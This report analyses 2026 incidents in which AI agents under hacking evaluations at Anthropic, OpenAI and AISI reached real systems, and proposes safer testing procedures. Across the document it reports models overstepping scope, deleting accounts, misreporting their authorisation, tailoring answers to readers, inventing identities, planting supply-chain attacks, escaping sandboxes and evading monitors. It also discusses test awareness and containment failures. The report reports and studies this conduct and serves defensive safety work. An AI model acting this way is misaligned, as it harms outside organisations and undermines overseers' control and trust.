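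The known rates vary widely. Anthropic's July review found about one break-in per 23,500 runs, and Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At AISI, about one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action. Anthropic's figure covers break-ins and AISI's covers unsanctioned actions, so the roughly 2,000-fold difference between them doesn't show that AISI's tests were that much more dangerous.

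Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts and actions such as registering accounts with outside services. AISI's total would probably be much lower by Anthropic's standard.

The tests also gave models different opportunities to cause trouble. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, even if it had no reason to look for a connection. AISI gave its agents internet access from the start, set them difficult tasks and sometimes misled them about whether the tasks had a permitted solution. More than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst.

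Some of the runs were also not independent. One AISI agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one bad run made others more likely. The four Opus 4.7 runs went wrong in the same way because they shared a misleading target name.

Finally, the reviews differed in thoroughness. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of 122 runs. Anthropic relied on an AI search of more than a thousand times as many runs. That search missed some transcripts, so its count of six runs is a minimum.

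Comparisons within one organisation's tests are more useful. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The exact percentages mean little, because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap between the models is informative. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

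### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task.) The company had a reasonable case, because the models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were. They used basic techniques to exploit access that had been left open, and they pursued no aims beyond the task. The newest of the three stopped once it recognised that it was dealing with a real company, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign.

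A false belief that the internet was simulated cannot explain the Opus 4.7 runs, because the model knew that the company was real. It thought that it had permission, and in later questioning it claimed to be authorised in 75 per cent of its answers. But when Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that its actions, which included account deletion, were not allowed.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It now attributes the incidents partly to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The research model had stopped, which seemed a hopeful sign in July, but it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the replays and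 may have been lucky the first time.

The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Besides ignoring signs that the internet was real, it gave different answers depending on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for signs that it doubted its own story, but considers the results inconclusive.

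Anthropic says a training decision probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. It had trained one version of the model with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task, but released another trained without them. Employees found the released version much more usable, and the company's tests showed only a small decline in alignment. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. The safety training that remained during the hacking tests was therefore weaker than it could have been, and the people relying on it had little way of knowing this.

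Anthropic still considers the misconfigured network the immediate cause, and believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It also notes that Claude never tried to hide its actions or work with other agents in these incidents. This is less reassuring given that, in AISI's tests, the same Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity, invented people to vouch for it and left offers of help for other agents. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover the AISI incident.

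The distinction may matter little to the victims. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, argued in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that if a company attacked by an AI agent filed a criminal complaint, prosecutors would have to investigate.

Most of the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and METR has not yet published findings.

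On the present evidence, an operational failure let Anthropic's models reach real organisations, and an alignment failure explains much of what Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did there. A closed network would have prevented the harm even if the model had been reckless. At AISI, the testers wanted the connection open, so the main protection for people outside was the models' own restraint, which failed in 10 runs.

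## Would tests with the safeguards on have told the evaluators enough?

Tests with every safeguard on would have shown how the finished products behave, but not the most the models could do. Evaluators have to remove some safeguards to measure ability. That doesn't mean they had to remove every safeguard they removed in 2026, or let the models near real targets.

### What each question requires

To test a model's ability, evaluators have to remove any safeguard that blocks the task itself, such as a classifier that stops the model from writing attack code. They can often keep a list of permitted targets, because a model can obey it and still show how well it attacks the targets on the list. They can often also keep a reviewer that vetoes only actions outside the list. Either safeguard might still make the model too cautious and lower its score.

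A test of the product should keep every safeguard on and include the prompts and tools that customers get. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI said that the settings in which its models went wrong during outside evaluators' tests did not reflect ordinary deployment. If both companies are right, the incidents reveal little about their products, and a customer would have learned more from a test with the safeguards on.

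Evaluators can test a safeguard only with challenges that reach it. To find out whether a sandbox holds, they have to switch off a classifier that would stop the attack earlier. They have to do the same to test a model's own restraint. In September 2026, AISI turned off the classifiers of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, to measure what it would attempt if nothing blocked it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

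| Question | What has to come off | What can usually stay on |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Classifiers and refusals that block the task | Rules on permitted targets, review of out-of-scope actions, containment |
| What will the product do? | Nothing | Everything customers get, plus containment |
| Does one safeguard work? | Whatever stops demands before they reach it | That safeguard and everything behind it |

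### OpenAI's experiments with its production safeguards

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym. Together, the production prompt and product software could cut this rate more than a hundredfold compared with OpenAI's lightweight research prompts. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer over records from the incident, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked.

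The results suggest that fairly ordinary safeguards would have made the July test much less dangerous. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, ran them itself, and designed the evaluation after it knew what had gone wrong. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the product software as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. It also says the rate "can" drop by this much, which may describe the best result rather than a typical one. The reviewer experiment replayed old records, which can't show what else an agent might have tried after its action was blocked.

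OpenAI gives the ratio but not the rates behind it. Suppose 5 per cent of agents attack outside systems under the lightweight prompts. In a test with 20,000 agents, that would be 1,000 attackers, and a hundredfold reduction would leave ten. Ten might be enough to cause harm, since in July a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

The most useful figure would be how many ExploitGym tasks the model still solved with the production prompt in place. If it solved almost as many as without the prompt, OpenAI could have measured its models' ability with about a hundredth as many attempts on outside systems. If it solved far fewer, testing with the prompt would have understated the model's ability, and OpenAI had a good reason to leave it out.

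### Working backwards from a guarded product

Evaluators could leave all the safeguards on and estimate what the model would do without them. A 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows that this approach can find flaws but can also easily mislead evaluators. Specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in the released product. They first thought that other security measures would prevent attackers from using them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team then combined the two vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

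CAISI found a serious problem without reducing the safeguards. But it nearly dismissed the flaws because working protections had masked them. A less persistent team would have reported that the product was secure.

When the safeguards are on, the estimate of a model's ability depends on how much they hold back, which changes with how long the attacker keeps trying. The UK government's summary of AISI's work, Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported in December 2025 that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system in some way. The time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. An evaluator who gives up after an hour would now report a much less capable model than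 an attacker could reach with several more hours of work.

### One safeguard at a time

Removing safeguards one at a time keeps the others in place and shows what each one contributes. A test of ability may lose very little this way, as long as only one safeguard blocks the task.

The method is much weaker at finding flaws in how safeguards work together. Suppose that a prompt and a classifier would each stop a certain attack alone. If evaluators remove only one, the other stops the attack, so the attack fails in both tests even though an attacker who gets past both safeguards succeeds every time. Evaluators would have to remove both at once to see this, and the number of on-off combinations grows quickly, from eight with three safeguards to 64 with six.

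### Weaker models and shorter runs

Testing a weaker model first is a good way to catch errors that take no skill to exploit, such as a network that someone forgot to close, but it does little to predict what a stronger model will do. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

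In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular found a similar jump on challenges involving real, off-the-shelf software. The success rate on the easiest set rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with Astra. Even a new version of the same model can make an estimate wrong. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete an AISI network called Cooling Tower, but a later version did so in three of ten attempts.

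Shorter runs limit the harm an agent can do, but they also limit how much of its ability evaluators can see. AISI found that raising the cap on computation changed both models' measured ability and how fast the whole field seemed to be advancing. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep improving beyond that.

A time limit on Zero Energy could have given misleading results. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would have scored zero out of 12 with a five-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so a one-day limit would have missed at least half of its successes. A developer might have concluded from either result that the model needed no special protection.

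### Simulated targets

Zero Energy ran on real software, so a successful attack was good evidence of skill, and the internet was switched off, so the attack put no outsiders at risk. But the test did not resemble a working company, because the network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and no security team to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in defences because it did not run well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

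AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra simulated everything, including the internet. It used a tool called Petri, in which another language model invents the response whenever the tested model runs a command or writes to a stranger. AISI designed the scenarios around the summer's accidents, including its own on the live internet, to see whether Astra would go out of bounds in the same way.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests, in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

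Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on the simulated internet.

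AISI learned a lot about Astra's restraint without putting any real target at risk. It learned much less about Astra's skill, because a language model determined whether each attack worked. A simulator may accept malicious code that would fail on a real computer, or misinterpret a clever method and reject it. The percentages therefore describe what Astra attempted, and "completed" means only that the attack worked in the simulation.

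AISI's live test in July offers a rough comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs, or 2.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent. One event in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 15 per cent, and the live figure included actions less serious than a completed attack, so the comparison shows only that the two results don't conflict.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and described a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in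 Testing* that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them.

Both rankings could be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse on a hacking task with its classifiers removed. The two sets of tests differed in both task and safeguards, so nobody can tell which explains the reversal. Still, evaluators who tested Astra only on everyday work would have missed its behaviour in AISI's scenarios.

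### When the model suspects a simulation

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that notices it is in a simulation may behave differently from how it would in the real world, and evaluators can't always tell when this happens.

Worries about models that adapt to tests were already influencing research in 2025. That December, AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. OpenClaw still identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can identify whose computer it is running on can presumably also guess that it is being tested.

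According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to recognise tests more often than its predecessor did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in his commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and adds that the older model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning. He expects later versions to always detect tests unless OpenAI changes course. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counting only the runs in which a model writes that it is being tested may therefore miss many in which it detects the test.

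Awareness could distort the results in either direction. A model that wants to look safe may hold back. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. Suppose Astra recognised the simulation in a share p of its runs and attacked in a fraction a of those, and in a fraction b of the rest. The rate that AISI observed is then

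pa + (1 − p)b = 0.292

AISI wants to know b, the attack rate when Astra treats its surroundings as real. If Astra recognised the simulation in 10 per cent of runs, b must be between 21 and 32 per cent, whatever Astra did in those runs. If it recognised the simulation in half of them, b could be anything from zero to 58 per cent. The simulation therefore loses most of its value for predicting real behaviour if Astra often recognises it.

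More realism would help with this, and a live internet connection is the most realistic option. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against its risks. But the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model may not believe a live connection is real. Evaluators could therefore expose strangers to an attack and still not learn how the model behaves when it thinks the strangers are real.

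### When the risk is worth taking

A reduced-safeguard test is justified if the decision it informs is worth more than the added risk, and if no safer test would inform that decision equally well. Evaluators should therefore count only what the riskier test adds to the best safer one. Suppose that a simulation has a 15 per cent chance of correcting a bad release decision, a riskier test has a 20 per cent chance, and the bad decision would cost society £1 billion. The riskier test is worth £200 million on its own but only £50 million more than the simulation, so it is justified only if it adds less than £50 million in expected harm, including harm to outsiders. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but to make the comparison, testers must at least name the decision and the best safer test.

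Some tests have informed important decisions. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that new results meant it could no longer rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its framework. Astra later built an attack that broke out of a web browser's own sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the critical level, and required safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged British organisations to take services off the internet where they could and to fix vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

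Other decisions depend on how a model behaves rather than on the most it can do. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or report accurately on its own work, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Evaluators can study both problems without giving a model a hacking task.

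The best argument for removing safeguards in a test is that doing so may make people safer, even those who never agreed to the test. Criminals will not keep safeguards on, and anyone with a model's weights can try to train them away. AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing a closed model without safeguards today therefore helps forecast what attackers may have within the year. A hospital can prepare if it is warned in time, but it gets no warning if evaluators test the model only with its safeguards on.

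But the tests put outsiders at risk without giving them a say, including Hugging Face and the programmers whom AISI's agents tried to deceive. The developer that runs a test also gains commercially from knowing its model is ready to sell, and it judges for itself whether the benefit to society is large enough. A benefit to the public does not compensate the company whose credentials were stolen. The knowledge gained is also not always as good as its defenders assume, since AISI found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

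Requiring every outsider's consent would rule out any activity that might harm a stranger, including driving and running power stations. Societies accept such activities when the risk to each person is small and someone other than the operator helps to limit that risk. An AI test that can reach the whole internet meets neither requirement if the testers alone decide to run it, so in most cases the consent objection seems decisive against connecting tests to the live internet. The objection is much weaker against a test like Zero Energy, where a mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended, but only to the simulated network.

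AISI's July test was hard to justify by this standard even before anything went wrong. AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, so no release or public warning depended on the result, and it could have accepted a less realistic comparison with the internet off. The institute replied that it exists to uncover such behaviour. This reply has some merit, because a simulation contains only the temptations its designers have thought of, and AISI built the September scenarios from accidents that had already happened. It acknowledges that finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem. But that is a reason to search for them deliberately, in tests where the AI cannot reach strangers, and AISI was not looking for them in July.

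The answer is less clear for ExploitGym. OpenAI needed to know how well its models could hack, and it could not have measured that with the classifiers on. It may also have needed to leave out the production prompt and the reviewer, depending on how much they would have lowered the score.

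## How can a test without safeguards be made safer?

After OpenAI decided to run ExploitGym without classifiers, it still had to choose what would replace them during the test. Engineers in other fields face the same decision when they disconnect an alarm to repair it or fly an aircraft faster than it has flown before. Their rules mostly concern timing, records and authority, and AI evaluators could adopt many of them with little change.

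### Bypasses in chemical plants

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic safety functions, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Technicians sometimes have to bypass a function (keep it from acting) to test or repair it while the plant runs. IEC 61511, the international standard for these functions, allows this only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures in place reduce the risk enough. For example, a worker with no other duties might watch a second gauge, ready to shut the valve by hand. The plant must also authorise each bypass, log it and set a time limit for it.

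The time limit matters because the risk grows with every hour. If the plant needs the function about once in ten years, the chance of needing it during an eight-hour bypass is about one in 11,000. If somebody forgets to end the bypass and it lasts 30 days, the chance rises to about one in 120.

A log can't prevent an accident by itself, but the next shift can read it to learn which safeguards are missing. On the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that day workers had removed its relief valve for maintenance. Gas leaked where the valve had been and exploded, and 167 people died. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders could have learned about the agents' message board in July from a shared log.

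US workplace rules for hazardous chemicals apply to temporary changes as well as permanent ones. Before making a change, a company has to consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. An evaluator could write a page answering the same questions for each classifier they switch off.

### Special tests at nuclear plants

The IAEA's requirements for operating nuclear plants (SSR-2/2) call for a specific safety review, and a special procedure with its own approval, before any test that existing procedures do not cover. In the United States, the regulation 10 CFR 50.59 requires a plant to get the regulator's permission for a test outside its safety analysis if the test would, for example, cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or create the possibility of a type of accident not already analysed.

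The criterion about new types of accident would be useful for AI. A hacking evaluation that was acceptable with last year's model may need a new review with this year's, even if the test hasn't changed. A rule like the American one would have required AISI to reconsider internet access before its July test because a much stronger model had arrived.

But the plant's own staff decide whether a test meets the criteria. The staff at Chernobyl regarded the turbine test as mainly electrical, so they might have judged that it met none of them. A reviewer from outside the test team helps only if they know how the equipment behaves under the planned conditions and have the power to refuse the test.

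### Small steps in flight testing

Test pilots approach dangerous conditions gradually. They do this, for example, when testing for flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can break a wing or tail within seconds. The pilot holds a steady speed, the crew shakes the structure, and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away, or its damping. The engineers clear a slightly higher speed only if the result is close to what they predicted. US rules for new airliner designs require adequate damping at every speed up to the limit of the test, with no large and rapid drop near that limit. With such a drop, a good result at one speed would be of little use in predicting the result at the next.

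Evaluators could start with a few agents and short runs, then increase one of these at a time. They can use the number of clean runs so far to judge how large the next step should be. If n independent runs pass without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate a clean record would occur about 5 per cent of the time. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, another 200 runs would produce about six incidents, and another 10,000 would produce about 300.

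Running a small first batch and reading the transcripts before starting the rest would probably have revealed the problem at AISI, where agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the runs had been independent, a first batch of 30 would have included at least one such run about 92 per cent of the time. At Anthropic, where about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, a first batch of 1,000 would have included no break-ins about 96 per cent of the time.

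Evaluators can detect trouble earlier if they count warning signs, such as an agent scanning machines outside its task, instead of waiting for a break-in. Even then, a small trial can miss dangers that appear only in a large one, such as those that arise when hundreds of agents share a message board.

### Limits on the affected area

Software companies deliberately break parts of their own services to see whether the rest keeps working, which is called chaos engineering. Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Practitioners first define what normal service looks like, such as how many films customers start each second. They then expose a small share of the traffic to the fault and stop the test if service gets noticeably worse. They call the area that a failure can affect its "blast radius", and minimising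 it is one of their published principles.

For an AI evaluation, this suggests dividing a large run into isolated groups of agents. If OpenAI had split its agents into groups of 100, each with its own package store and credentials, a stolen key would have been useful to at most 100 agents. Other groups could still have found the same flaw in their own copies of the package store, so this would have slowed the spread without fixing the flaw.

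Containing a test is also easier for chaos engineers, because a failed server does not look for ways to affect other machines, whereas an agent may. Evaluators therefore have to limit the possible damage by cutting connections, because telling the agent which machines to attack will not reliably confine it to them.

### Leveson's hazard analysis

All these practices work better if testers know what they are trying to prevent. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed a method for identifying this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas described in their 2018 *STPA Handbook*. Older methods usually start from a part that breaks. Leveson treats safety as a matter of control, because an accident can also happen when every part works as designed but a person or program gives the wrong command.

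Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, then identify the states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad circumstances. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. They check each command for four kinds of error: failing to give it, giving it when it is dangerous, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, they work out how each error could happen.

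For ExploitGym, the analysis might start with three losses: harm to outsiders, loss of control over OpenAI's own systems, and a misleading test result. The hazards would include agents that can act on systems outside the test, agents that can exchange information without approval, and staff who don't know what the agents are doing.

In a simplified control structure, company leaders approve runs and restarts, and the evaluation team chooses the tasks, budgets and network settings. The test software starts and stops the agents. The agents send requests to the package service, which selects what to fetch for them. Transcripts, scores and security alerts go back to staff, some of whom report to the leaders.

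| Control action | When it is unsafe | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The package service fetches a file for an agent | The agent has chosen the outside address | The service holds only files that staff loaded beforehand and has no outside connection |
| On-call staff stop a run | They let it continue after agents scan other systems | A scan outside the task stops the run automatically |
| Leaders approve a restart | They do so before anyone knows how the agents got out | A restart requires a written account of the route and a test showing that it is closed |
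| Responders search for what agents changed | They stop once they have fixed the known flaw | The search continues until staff can explain every unexpected file, account and key |

The remedy for an unsafe action depends on why people took it. On-call staff might let a run continue because they think the network block makes scanning harmless, because they cannot see where the traffic goes, or because they fear the consequences of stopping it. A better alert only helps them see the traffic. If they lack the authority to stop a run, or will have to justify every false alarm to an annoyed research team, somebody has to change the rules.

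A good table is easy to write after an accident, but an analyst could have written the constraint on the package service beforehand without foreseeing the particular flaw in Artifactory. The analyst needed only to consider what would happen if the service fetched something from an address that an agent had picked. The message board would have been harder to predict, because the analyst would have had to think of agents on separate tasks as able to command and inform one another.

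Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software. But a longer list is not always more useful, and STPA gives no probabilities, so testers still have to decide which scenarios deserve money and time.

### A procedure for AI evaluations

Evaluators can combine these practices into a procedure that begins with the safeguard they want to remove. They should list everything it does, including effects that nobody intended, and decide which of these the test still needs. For a classifier in a hacking evaluation, the list might look like this:

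| What the classifier does | Compensating measure during the test |
|---|---|
| Blocks requests for attack code | None, because the test needs the code |
| Blocks attacks on systems that nobody asked the model to attack | No connection to any system outside the test |
| Interrupts a long series of hacking steps | A cap on time and attempts, which only a person can extend |
| Leaves a record of blocked requests | A live monitor that uses network traffic as well as the agent's own log |

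They then check whether the measures share a cause of failure. For each measure, they can list the software it runs on, the credentials that control it, where it gets its data, who maintains it and who supplied it. Anything listed under more than one measure needs an explanation, because it could make them fail together. At OpenAI, Artifactory would have been listed under both the internet block and the separation between agents.

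Testers can check the containment before the real run. A simple script on every machine can try to reach public internet addresses. For a stronger check, the testers can put a capable model inside and instruct it to get out. This is itself a test with reduced safeguards, so they need an outer barrier that does not depend on the one they are testing. They could disconnect the whole site from the internet and place a decoy machine just outside the inner barrier. An agent that escapes would then reach the decoy instead of someone else's machine, and the testers would learn about the flaw.

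The testers also write down in advance what will end the run. At Macondo, nobody had decided which pressure readings would count as a failure, so the crew could persuade itself that the well had passed. Useful stop conditions for an AI test include traffic to a public address, a credential that no one issued, and messages between agents that should be separate. The person on call should be able to stop the run without asking permission, but restarting it should require approval from someone more senior.

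Published frameworks often leave unclear who has the authority to pause or restrict a model. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from older industries to a generic AI developer that they had pieced together from company disclosures. They found no one named in the public record as having this authority. One named role could approve temporary use before an audit was finished, but none could withdraw that approval.

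After the test, someone has to confirm that every safeguard has been restored. In the accident at Three Mile Island, operators took eight minutes to discover that two valves on the emergency water supply were shut, quite possibly since a test two days earlier. After a test on an AI system, staff should switch the classifier back on and check that it blocks a request it ought to block. They should also revoke the credentials used in the test and delete whatever the agents left behind. Finally, they need to know whether anyone has used the transcripts to train another model, which might learn to behave the same way.

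### What the organisations changed

OpenAI has announced the most changes and described them in the most detail. In July it removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. Its new design puts untrusted model code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet. By November it had gone further, and its current view, given in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is that frontier training should have no live internet access.

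According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity, then pass suspicious cases to other models that read its reasoning and actions. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, on-call staff let the run continue.

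Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack through the new system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents left their sandbox. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the system had to find.

A real incident in September was more informative. During training, a model used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the live internet and contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, agents had reached the internet eleven days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them. The monitoring had clearly improved, but the network block failed again after weeks of work to strengthen it.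 The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

OpenAI then asked its strongest models to try to break through the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Agents had done roughly the same things in July without being asked.

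In November the company introduced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the number is still authorised before producing output. Once a job is told to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, requests for output are refused until it recovers, which engineers call "failing closed".

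The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. On 19 July, OpenAI lost hours before that point, so deciding sooner would have helped more than a faster kill switch. Stopping the model also does not undo what it has already started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running, and a malicious package already on a public site would remain there.

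Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It acknowledged that it or Irregular could have checked every internet connection beforehand, watched the logs live and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic promised to monitor transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more strictly.

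AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. It also said it was building finer network controls into its simulated networks, introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. Its later tests are consistent with these promises, since Zero Energy ran without internet access and the September test of GPT-6 Astra used a simulated internet.

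Nearly all the evidence for these improvements comes from the organisations that made them:

| Change | Status, by the organisation's account | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no live internet in frontier training | In force | No published result |
| OpenAI: live monitoring of training and evaluations | In use; caught the September escape | No published result |
| OpenAI: Control Room | In use | No published result |
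| Anthropic: transcript monitoring and supplier checks | Promised in July | METR is reviewing the incidents; no findings yet |
| AISI: justified internet access, live monitoring and task checks | Partly in use, partly under way | METR review planned after the incident |

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its investigation, but confirming how an attack happened does not test the new defences. METR's review of Anthropic concerns the incidents, so even a favourable report may not show whether the new checks work. In a convincing test, outsiders would choose the attacks, run them without warning the monitoring staff, and publish how many succeeded. According to CIOL, OpenAI has also not said how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

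### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally become safety cases, but calls this "an aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore platforms since the inquiry into Piper Alpha.

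*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had similarly argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. The incidents of 2026 strengthened that argument, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Under the proposal described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would clean up tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. After a safety analysis of the exercise, they would use versions of the model still in training to attack its sandbox and every service it could reach. They would also store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, to address the worry that agents might fake their own records.

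Several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the executives responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also need a way to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model.

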